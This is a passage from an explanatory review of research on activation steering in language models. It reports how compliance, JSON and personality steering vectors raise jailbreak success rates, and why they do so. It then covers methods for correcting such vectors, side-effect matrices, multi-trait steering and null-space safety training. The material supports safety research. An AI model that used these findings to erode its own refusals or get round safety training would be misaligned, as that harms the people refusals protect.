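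Both vectors had the intended effect. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, from 9% to 6% in Llama 2 7B, and from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 8B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 points. Xiong and colleagues then gave the models 400 harmful requests, first unmodified and then with an automated attack that had no access to the steering. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

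| Model | Requests | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Direct | 0 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| | With attack | 77.0 | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Direct | 2.0 | 20.0 | 38.5 |
| | With attack | 71.0 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Direct | 3.2 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| | With attack | 71.0 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Predictably, a vector against refusals also weakens justified ones. It is more worrying that the JSON vector lowers refusals too, though the size of this effect is uncertain. On a second set of harmful requests, the drop was 2 to 15 percentage points when scored by one automatic judge and only 3 to 5 when scored by another. Even for unsteered Llama 3 8B, the first judge scored 25% of the responses as refusals and the second scored 86%. Two other automated attacks, which the researchers tried only on Llama 2 with 50 requests, succeeded four and six percentage points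 more often with the JSON vector, which amounts to two and three more requests.

The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* reports that steering vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning also weaken safety. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *The Rogue Scalpel*, which found that even steering in random directions can compromise safety.

Xiong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that steering changes the first few words of an answer, which largely determine whether the model refuses. They compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models and found that the KL divergence was largest for the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests. Steering towards JSON, for example, makes an opening bracket more likely, which leaves less probability for "I cannot". Once an answer has begun in the requested format, the model tends to continue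 it.

Their other explanation is the shrinking margin from the example above. Even if a JSON vector is unrelated to harm, w·v can be slightly negative, and a small shift is enough for requests that were only just above the threshold. To support this, they projected activations from Llama 3 8B onto a plane and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. Steering moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts across the line with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. These percentages are higher than the shares of direct requests the model answered, which were 38.5% and 20%. They used t-SNE, which distorts distances, and they describe the projection as qualitative.

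They tried one remedy on Llama 3 8B, computing the compliance vector from 50 harmless prompts with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. Direct harmful requests then succeeded 5% of the time instead of 36%, and the automated attack 76% instead of 93%, both close to the unsteered model's rates. Unsteered Llama 3 already refused only 2% of the harmless prompts, and the new vector reduced this to 1%, so a vector with no effect would have scored about as well. The result therefore need not contradict the false-refusal experiments, in which the same kind of data hardly helped.

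### Steering for personality

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* covers more behaviours, using nine vectors for traits and attitudes such as sycophancy, openness, a survival instinct and self-awareness (here meaning confidence in one's abilities as a text model). The researchers computed each vector from multiple-choice questions by subtracting the activations for one answer letter from those for the other. They applied the vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and tested 100 harmful requests with and without two simple attacks.

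Without an attack, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 points. With an attack, the rate rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the vector. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it, which makes sense for traits that involve going along with others. But vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect.

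A lower success rate wasn't necessarily an improvement. In the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights also caused many more false refusals, while the self-awareness vector reduced them. These vectors evidently changed how readily the models refused requests in general.

The paper attributes this to overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how strongly the vector affected one of the attacks. However, each model had only nine vectors, and Ong and colleagues found such similarity a poor predictor across a much larger set of behaviours.

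The paper's attempted repair also suggests that the overlap is only part of the cause. The researchers ablated the refusal direction from each steering vector, but the average change in the success rate shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5 14B, the average change under one attack fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed component. Similarity to the refusal direction might also only correlate with the main cause of the damage.

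The paper cites its knowledge tests as evidence that the weaker refusals aren't due to general damage. This evidence is shaky because steering may not have been active during the TriviaQA test. Each of the four Qwen models got the same score, to one decimal place, at every steering strength. In later measurements on Qwen2.5 14B, subtracting a self-awareness vector lowered the TriviaQA score by 9.5 points.

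### Searching for a safer vector

Those measurements are from Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers. They no longer assume that the refusal direction is the right one to remove. They search for a direction r whose ablation makes the steering vector v safe, and then scale the result back to the length of v. (They call the method CAST, but it has no connection with conditional activation steering.)

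The search minimises a safety loss on 1,844 harmful requests, some of them placed inside one of three kinds of jailbreak. The loss compares how likely the model is, with and without steering, to produce words typical of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry", among its first four tokens. A word with probability p before steering and q after it contributes p·log(p/q), its term in the KL divergence. For "cannot" with p = 0.8, the contribution is 0.55 if steering lowers the probability to 0.4 and −0.09 if steering raises it to 0.9. The search can therefore lower the loss by making the model refuse more than it did before steering.

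By itself, this would favour a vector that makes the model refuse everything, so Li and Kasneci add two constraints. On prompts that bring out the target behaviour, the KL divergence between the new and the original steered model must stay below a small limit. On 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, refusal words must not become more likely than in the unsteered model. Each constraint's weight in the total loss rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it is met. The final vector isn't guaranteed to meet both limits exactly, but in practice it came close.

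The constraints were essential. The table shows changes relative to unsteered Llama 3.1 8B when the target is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. A judge model rated corrigibility from 0 to 10.

| Vector | Attack success (points) | Behaviour score | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Corrected, both constraints | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
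| Without the limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| Without the limit on the target behaviour | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Without either | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

### How much safety returned

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on three models, using direct requests and six kinds of attack, three of which were not used in the search. The table gives the average success rate in percent, with the worst case in brackets.

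| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The improvement also held for the three new attacks, and at strengths up to three times those used in the search on the two smaller models and six times on the largest. It was less complete at the highest strength. Li and Kasneci report that, averaged over the three behaviours, no attack's success rate rose more than 5 points above its rate on the unsteered model. But with the corrigibility vector at a strength of 1.5, the success rate of one attack on Llama still rose by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 points with the original vector.

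On average, the corrected vectors achieved 105% of the original vectors' effect on the target behaviours in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5 14B. False refusals on XSTest were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level. Some original vectors had made Llama refuse fewer harmless prompts, and the correction removed most of that improvement. For example, the original corrigibility vector lowered false refusals by 5.6 points, and the corrected one lowered them by only 1.8.

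The method also worked for a vector that has no obvious link to safety. Steering Qwen2.5 7B towards shorter answers raised the average success rate by 8 points. The corrected vector shortened answers just as much, but lowered the rate to 12.3 points below the unsteered model's.

But the correction protects only what the search measures. At a strength of 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. In other cases, the correction slightly raised or lowered general ability.

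Each vector also needs its own search, which takes at least 90 minutes on one processor. The directions found for different behaviours are similar (cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84), but not similar enough to use one direction for every vector. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, steering raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. Removing the direction found by a separate search for that vector lowered the rate to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

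### One harmful component?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes from a separable component of the steering vector, and that a single direction is enough to capture it. Removing two, four or eight directions did not improve the overall balance between safety and the target behaviour.

That comparison can't show how many directions matter. The parts removed from a single vector add up to one vector, so removing eight directions always has the same result as removing one suitably chosen direction. Any differences between these versions must come from how well the search went.

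The method can also add an effect that v did not have. Suppose the first axis represents the target behaviour, the second represents refusal, and v is (1, 0), which has no effect on refusal. If r is (0.71, −0.71), the method removes (½, −½) from v and leaves (½, ½). Scaling this back to length one gives (0.71, 0.71), which pushes the model towards refusal as much as towards the target behaviour. In general, a suitable r can turn v into any vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees away.

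The search may therefore have added some refusal as well as removing harm. This would explain why attacks on both Qwen models succeeded less often than without steering, since removing a harmful part wouldn't be expected to do that on its own. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to use the vector. The experiments show that, for these behaviours, there is a vector with nearly the same effect and little or no loss of safety.

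Such a vector may not exist for every behaviour. Li and Kasneci tested six behaviours, using one vector at a time on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and none of the vectors was meant to reduce refusals. A vector against false refusals would have to lower harm scores on harmless prompts to meet the constraint on the target behaviour, while the safety loss would push it to raise them on jailbreaks. If the two kinds of prompt differ as little as in the example with scores of 2 and 1.8, no constant vector can do both.

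## Sixty-seven behaviours, each measured while another is steered

Researchers found the weakened refusals because they suspected and tested for them. Other side effects may go unnoticed because nobody tests for them. To search more widely, Ong and colleagues steered 67 behaviours one at a time in three open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B) and had a judge model rate the answers on all 67. The behaviours include coding habits, such as making the smallest possible fix, as well as empathy, humour and strictness in refusing. For each model, the results form a cross-effect matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

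### Computing one entry

Each steering vector is the usual difference of averages, computed from about 50 pairs of prompts. Ong and colleagues add it to every token at one middle layer, at five evenly spaced strengths. They set the range of strengths separately for each behaviour, as wide as possible without making the text degenerate.

A behaviour can change only on prompts where it could appear, so the experiment uses six sets of 16 prompts. An angry complaint about a crashing app gives the model a chance to show empathy, and "Book me a flight" gives it a chance to ask a clarifying question. With four answers per prompt at each of five strengths, each behaviour requires 96 × 5 × 4 = 1,920 answers, or about 128,000 per model for all 67 behaviours.

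The judge, Gemma 4 31B, rates nearly all the behaviours from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fit a straight line to the ratings of behaviour j as the strength of vector i increases. The average slope over all prompts is M_ij, and multiplying it by the width w_i of the range of strengths gives the total change in the rating:

Δ_ij = w_i · M_ij

If the rating for giving examples rises by 5 points per unit of strength, and the range of strengths is 0.04 wide, the entry is 0.2. Ong and colleagues count an entry as a side effect only if the slope differs reliably from zero across the prompts, after correcting for the thousands of entries they test. They also drop the row for any vector that fails to change the behaviour it is meant to change, which leaves 52, 52 and 47 rows for the three models.

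As a control, they steered in random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength. Ratings changed by about 0.007, compared with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 for the side effects. The control was six measurements with one random seed, so it can't rule out that some random directions do harm, as *The Rogue Scalpel* reported for safety.

### Many side effects, few patterns

Side effects appeared in 33% of the tested entries for Gemma 3 4B, 49% for Gemma 3 12B and 50% for Qwen2.5 7B. Steering one behaviour therefore caused 22 to 33 side effects on average, depending on the model. The experiment could detect changes down to about 0.1 points, and a larger one would probably find more side effects.

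Some side effects were as large as one would want from deliberate steering. When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B to explain its policies more clearly, its rating for initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) rose by 1.09 points. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

The rows of the matrix resemble each other. In all three models, a single pattern explains about 64% of the variance. It would explain all of it if every row were a multiple of the same list of 67 numbers. The pattern contrasts terse answers with elaborate ones that include examples, explanations and extra suggestions. Many different steering vectors evidently make a model say more or less, whatever else they do.

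This pattern in the side effects could be an artefact of a judge that rates long answers higher on many behaviours at once. But in unsteered answers, the strongest pattern among the same ratings explains only 9% to 10% of the variance. Differences in length also account for at most 19% of the cross-effects. About half of the individual side effects remain largely unchanged when the side-effect pattern is removed, and in the two Gemma models it accounts for less than half of the effects on four core safety behaviours. Checking whether steered answers have become longer or shorter would therefore be a poor safety test.

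### Why similarity can't predict the direction

Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness makes it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that affect each other, the two effects have opposite signs. When Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts in half and compared the halves, the signs stayed the same in nearly all of these pairs.

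Cosine similarity can't account for such a pair, because the similarity of v₁ to v₂ is the same as that of v₂ to v₁. The effects can differ because the direction that produces a behaviour need not be the direction in which the model registers it. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are

v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8)

and that an activation h expresses A to the extent h·r_A and B to the extent h·r_B, with

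r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (0.5, 1)

Adding v_A raises A by 1 and B by 0.5. Adding v_B raises B by 1.1 but lowers A by 0.2. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0.6, and any forecast based on it alone predicts the same sign for both side effects, so it gets one of them wrong.

Asymmetry is only part of the problem. A symmetric measure must get exactly one sign wrong in each opposite pair, which amounts to 9% to 13% of the signs among mutually coupled behaviours, but it could still get the rest right. In practice, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects for behaviours that Ong and colleagues had left out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. The best version also differed between models, so choosing it would require the measured matrix.

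Another reason may be that a behaviour has no unique steering vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random vectors at right angles to the steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. This changed the effect of steering by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. If the steering vector and the random vectors have the same length, two vectors altered this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, although they steer almost equally well. The similarity between vectors for different behaviours must then be partly accidental.

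Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, did no better. Its correlation with the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models, between −0.11 and −0.22, so a low similarity is no evidence that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues used borderline requests without jailbreaks, so this result doesn't strictly contradict *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, which found a close relationship under jailbreak attacks.

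### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues propose treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently. It needs three things:

1. the steering vector v_i of the behaviour to be steered;
2. a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steered layer;
3. for each measured behaviour, a linear probe r_j that predicts the judge's rating from the later activation.

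The forecast is

(W v_i)·r_j

If the layers in between halve the first entry of v_B in the example above and leave the second unchanged, v_B arrives as (0.3, 0.8), and its forecast effect on A is −0.5 instead of −0.2. Ong and colleagues used between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model to fit W and the probes, compared with the 128,000 answers needed to measure the matrix.

They tested the method on steered behaviours whose rows had been held out. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

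| Forecast based on | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe alone, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe and W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measured row of the most similar behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| (Limit set by measurement noise) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours for which the probes were reliable. Across all 67 behaviours, the method's correlations drop to between 0.22 and 0.30.

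The method is better at forecasting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts, Ong and colleagues got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. But cosine similarity, applied to its own largest forecasts, was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the differences are within the margin of error. The method's clearest advantage over cosine similarity is that it can also make forecasts for behaviours that have no working steering vector.

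The flagged list of risks is incomplete. It contained only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of effects, although for those it did contain, the predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time. Checking the behaviours that usually change most, whatever is steered, finds more of these large effects, but it requires a matrix that somebody has already measured.

The ratings are another weak point. A second judge model ranked answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached the preset standard for only four. Some entries may therefore reflect the judge models' ratings more than what a reader would notice.

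### The same behaviours keep moving

In the cross-effect matrix, the size of a side effect depends much more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour alone accounts for 34% to 49% of the variance in size, and the steered one for 5% to 15%. This fits the results of Siu and colleagues, who used five steering methods and 17 existing datasets. Social behaviours and moral or political judgements changed most, whether the researchers steered towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucination or away from social bias.

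The side effects differed between models. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text made Gemma 2 2B choose left-leaning political statements more often, while Llama 3.1 8B chose right-leaning ones more often. Steering towards harmful answers severely worsened Llama's moral judgements and explicit bias but hardly affected Qwen2.5 7B's. A company would therefore have to repeat such tests for every model it steers. Conditional steering didn't reliably prevent side effects either. When it was used against hallucination, Llama answered more harmful requests and became more biased.

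Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, looked for the cause of such asymmetries in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment uses five kinds of request that a model might refuse: harmful, deceptive, sexual, infringing copyright, or against policy. For each kind, they found the two directions in which activations differ most between instructions to comply and instructions to follow safety policies strictly. They ablated both directions and measured the change in

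log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

for every kind of request. On Llama 3 8B, ablation changed this margin by 4.06 on average for the kind it was aimed at and by 3.71 for the others. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected harmful and sexual ones, while the reverse had little effect.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that two kinds of request can affect each other if their directions overlap, and that the effect is strong if the ablated directions also lie close to those that separate refusing from complying. Overlap alone predicted the size of the effect poorly, with a correlation of about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B. Mistral Small 24B showed a different trend.

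A direction that all refusals share could partly explain the large cross-effects. Sharma and colleagues removed the general refuse-or-comply directions when they computed overlap, but not from the directions they ablated. Ablating a shared direction would change all five margins even if the five kinds of request had nothing else in common. Their random control is also weak, because two random directions contain almost nothing of an activation with thousands of entries. Removing them therefore changes little, and the effects were 147 to 319 times smaller than those of ablating the refusal directions. The random vectors that Ong and colleagues added at high strength are a fairer comparison.

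Fine-tuning may partly explain why steering is imprecise. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered models against social stereotypes before and after fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. An aggregate score can hide this side effect. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours have to share them.

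Steering vectors of equal length may do different amounts of damage if activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) therefore estimates the damage from both the size and the direction of a shift. The same choice of metric arises in robotics, where it hardly mattered on a real arm. On Qwen2.5 14B, the estimated damage correlated with accuracy on six tests more strongly than −0.9. Steering strength may explain part of this correlation, since stronger steering would both raise the estimate and lower accuracy.

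### Steering several behaviours at once

When someone steers a model to be both warm and honest, steering each behaviour also affects the other. Adding two steering vectors that point in similar directions overshoots, as it did for the robot arm with two tasks, and adding opposing vectors cancels part of each.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a single rotation. It describes each trait by its steering vector and a second direction, the main remaining difference between examples with and without the trait. It then computes perpendicular axes, E, for the space that all these directions span. The method splits an activation h into a part inside this space, EEᵀh, and a remainder, which it leaves unchanged. The trait directions keep their original angles to one another even though the axes are perpendicular.

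For each token, the method measures the component of the activation along each trait's unit vector b_k. Traits that already point the right way get a weight of zero, and the others get a weight equal to their shortfall:

g_k = max(0, −h·b_k)

The method then rotates the part inside the space towards the weighted sum of the b_k, keeping its length the same. An optional addition strengthens traits that were weak to begin with. The trait furthest off at a given token has the most influence, so there is no fixed order of priority.

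A trait with a weight of zero is not protected while another is steered. Suppose the trait directions are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (−2, 1). The components are −2 and 2, so only the first trait needs correction, and the second gets a weight of zero. If the rotation reverses only the first entry, the activation becomes (2, 1), and the second trait's component falls from 2 to −0.4. ORBIT does nothing to prevent this drop, although a later layer can correct it because ORBIT steers at every layer. The robot's task-priority law would have kept the second component at 2.

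Ghasemi and colleagues tried all combinations of up to three of five tones of voice, and of three of five character traits, such as humour, empathy and deception. A judge model rated each steered trait from 0 to 10. The table gives the average ratings when three traits are steered at once.

| Model | Traits | Unsteered | Added vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tone | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
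| | Character | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tone | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| | Character | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tone | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| | Character | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

ORBIT was much better than addition at changing character, but no better at combining three tones on the two larger models. Accuracy on six short tests of general ability mostly stayed within three points of the unsteered model's. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the perpendicular axes, because ORBIT also has a gate and acts at every layer, while the added vectors act at only a few. Simpler ways of combining rotations failed to steer more than one trait, which suggests that the shared space helps. The main evaluation rated only the steered traits and coherence, so it doesn't show whether other behaviours changed.

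*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) sets the component along the steering vector to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. This is like the target rule in the honesty experiments, but without a gate. With two traits, the result depends on the order in which they are steered. Let the steering vectors be u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and let h be (2, 3). Setting the component along u₁ to 4 gives (4, 3). Setting the component along u₂ to 0 then gives (0, 0), which undoes the first change. The order of steering therefore creates an unintended priority among the traits, with the last one taking precedence.

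Ogasawara and colleagues remove this dependence by changing coordinates. They write the relevant part of h as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ and set z₁ and z₂ separately. In the example, h is −2u₁ + 5u₂, and setting z₁ to 4 and z₂ to 0 gives 4u₁ in either order. The steering vectors are perpendicular only in the new coordinates. In the model's activations, the angle between them is unchanged, so 4u₁ still has a component of 3.2 along u₂. If later layers respond to that component, the second trait is still active.

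The tests, mostly on Llama 2 7B, used multiple-choice questions about closely related traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of the other. The average standard deviation was 1.51 when they added vectors. When they set components one after the other, it was 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the one they set last. With the new coordinates, it was 0.83 in either order, so both traits are treated equally, but control is weaker over the trait that would otherwise have been set last.

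Most of the improvement in how far a trait could be moved came from setting values instead of adding them. With the other trait steered down, the average range was 1.55 for addition and 3.22 for setting components, with or without the new coordinates. With the other trait steered up, the average range was 1.79 for addition, 3.04 for setting components without the new coordinates, and 3.51 for setting them with the new coordinates.

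The new coordinates can't improve plain addition, because adding an amount to z₁ still moves the activation by the same amount along u₁. Yet in an experiment that aimed for less sycophancy and more warmth, Ogasawara and colleagues report that the change of coordinates raised warmth under addition from 30% to 42%. Different step sizes might explain this. Setting the coordinates instead of adding to them gave 43%. All three results are well below the unsteered model's 61.5%, so the model still lost much of its warmth when steered against sycophancy.

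### Right angles between vectors

One could also make the steering vectors themselves truly perpendicular. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) did this for the Big Five personality traits from psychology. A judge model rated personality from 1 to 5, and the table shows the difference in ratings between steering Llama 3 8B up and down.

| Steered trait | Effect on it, original | Largest effect on another trait | Effect on it, perpendicular | Largest effect on another trait |
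|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 | 2.9 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 |

Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the average largest side effect only from 3.1 to 2.9, which is about as large as the intended effect. It also seems to have made the text less fluent. When extraversion was steered up, fluency fell from 4.9 to about 3.8, although the 4.9 comes from an earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). That paper found that strictly perpendicular vectors made steering much less effective, and suggested that the components the vectors share keep activations within their natural range.

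Other researchers report better separation. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the five vectors one after another so that they are nearly perpendicular, and reports precise control of all five traits at once. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness, although the two vectors weren't quite perpendicular. This result covers only one pair of traits, and many pairs in the cross-effect matrix also show little or no coupling.

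Making steering vectors perpendicular to each other can fail for the same reason that similarity fails to predict side effects. In the earlier example, v_B = (0.6, 0.8) lowers behaviour A by 0.2. Removing its overlap with v_A = (1, 0) and restoring its length gives (0, 1), which lowers A by 1. The vector (0.71, 0.71) leaves A unchanged because it is perpendicular to r_A. It raises B by 1.06, almost as much as v_B does, even though it is more similar to v_A than v_B is.

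A steering vector should therefore be perpendicular to the directions in which the model registers the protected behaviours, rather than to the vectors that steer them. In the forecasting method these directions are Wᵀr_j. Projecting them out would be the closest equivalent to the robot's projector, which depends on how a motion affects the protected task. Even 66 protected behaviours would take up only 66 of an activation's thousands of dimensions. But W and the probes forecast the measured effects poorly, with a rank correlation of less than 0.4. Some behaviours may also be inseparable in the text itself, because an answer can't become much terser and still give as many examples.

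## Training the model so that the change does less damage

Most of the methods so far leave the model as it is and protect its other abilities through the choice of vector, gate or edit. The alternative is to build that protection into training. Safety training also causes a loss of general ability, which researchers call the alignment tax, and some try to avoid it with a projector like AlphaEdit's. Others use steering vectors during training, so that the model tolerates steering later or doesn't need it.

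### Projecting every training step

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use reinforcement learning to train models to refuse harmful requests. Their method, NSPO, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, has four steps:

1. They run the original model on 1,000 examples of everyday instructions, mathematics and code. For each weight matrix W, they collect its inputs as the columns of a matrix K.
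2. They build a projector P from K as in AlphaEdit, with an eigenvalue threshold of 0.0005, so that PK is close to zero.
3. The model writes several answers to each prompt in a safety dataset, and a classifier, Llama Guard 4, scores them. From each score they subtract the group's average, and they divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers pass, those two get +1 and the others −1.
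4. They compute the gradient G, the direction in which W would have to change to make the safety loss rise fastest, and replace W with W − ηGP, where η is the learning rate. This makes answers with positive scores more probable.

Ordinary training would use G instead of GP. For a single token with input k, G is a column g times the row kᵀ, so GP is g(Pk)ᵀ. Suppose the protected inputs all lie along (1, 0), and a token in a harmful request has the input (3, 1). An ordinary step changes this token's output by −10ηg, and a projected step changes it by −ηg. The projected step leaves the protected outputs unchanged, but the model learns more slowly from this token and would learn nothing from a token with the input (3, 0).

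The standard version of this training, GRPO, protects general ability with a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. NSPO drops this penalty because the penalty also pulls the model back towards the original's unsafe answers.

### What the proofs guarantee

The proof that general ability survives is the same as AlphaEdit's. If PK = 0, then

(W − ηGP)K = WK

This holds for steps of any size. Since P stays fixed throughout training, it also holds for the sum of all the steps, so the guarantee applies to the trained model. But like AlphaEdit's guarantee, it covers only inputs in the span of the recorded inputs.

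The proof also assumes an exact null space and plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each weight's step separately, which can undo the projection. For example, a step along the projected gradient (2, −1) leaves the output for the protected input (1, 2) unchanged, but rescaling both entries to the same size gives (1, −1), which changes that output.

The guarantee for safety is weaker. The inner product of G and GP is ‖GP‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step along −GP doesn't increase the safety loss. This is a first-order argument, using only the slope at the current weights. It doesn't show whether the chosen learning rate is small enough, how far the loss will fall before GP reaches zero, or whether the trained model will refuse requests unlike those in its training data.

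Some methods also protect general ability only to first order. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradients of the loss on several general tasks and removes from each safety gradient the part that lies in their span. Suppose the loss on a general task is a² + b², where a and b are two weights, and the model is at (1, 0). The gradient there is (2, 0), so a step of (0, 0.1) is perpendicular to it, yet the loss rises from 1 to 1.01. Ten such steps double the loss. If the gradient is recomputed before every step, ten steps of the same length, each perpendicular to the current gradient, raise the loss only to 1.10.

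Sun and colleagues therefore recompute their protected directions at regular intervals and state that the method offers no global guarantee. In their main experiment, the method raised the average gain across ten tests of safety and general ability from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama 3.1 8B.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. It argues that projecting updates away from protected directions works only temporarily, because the curvature of the loss leads training back into those directions. This objection is strongest for methods that protect gradients, as in the example. NSPO's fixed projector prevents such drift on the recorded inputs, to the extent that its null space is exact, but not on other inputs.

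### Results for safety and general ability

Niu and colleagues used NSPO to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 11,000 samples, 40% of a public safety dataset. They compared it with eight other training methods, which used the whole dataset, on seven tests of safety and seven of general ability. The table includes the two strongest competitors, W-DOOR and BFPO. W-DOOR trains the model on refusals while making harmful answers less likely, and BFPO trains it on comparisons between answers rated for both helpfulness and safety. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

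| Model | Version | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 96.2 | 75.4 |
| | W-DOOR | 2.8 | 30.5 | 62.5 | 91.6 | 71.1 |
| | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 64.0 | 97.2 | 78.3 |
| | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 93.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 94.4 | 81.7 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 57.9 |
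| | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 71.7 | 95.2 | 83.9 |
| | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |

NSPO made both models much safer with little loss of general ability. W-DOOR did slightly better than NSPO on SORRY-Bench with Qwen, but lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 24 points. BFPO preserved general ability at least as well as NSPO but improved safety much less.

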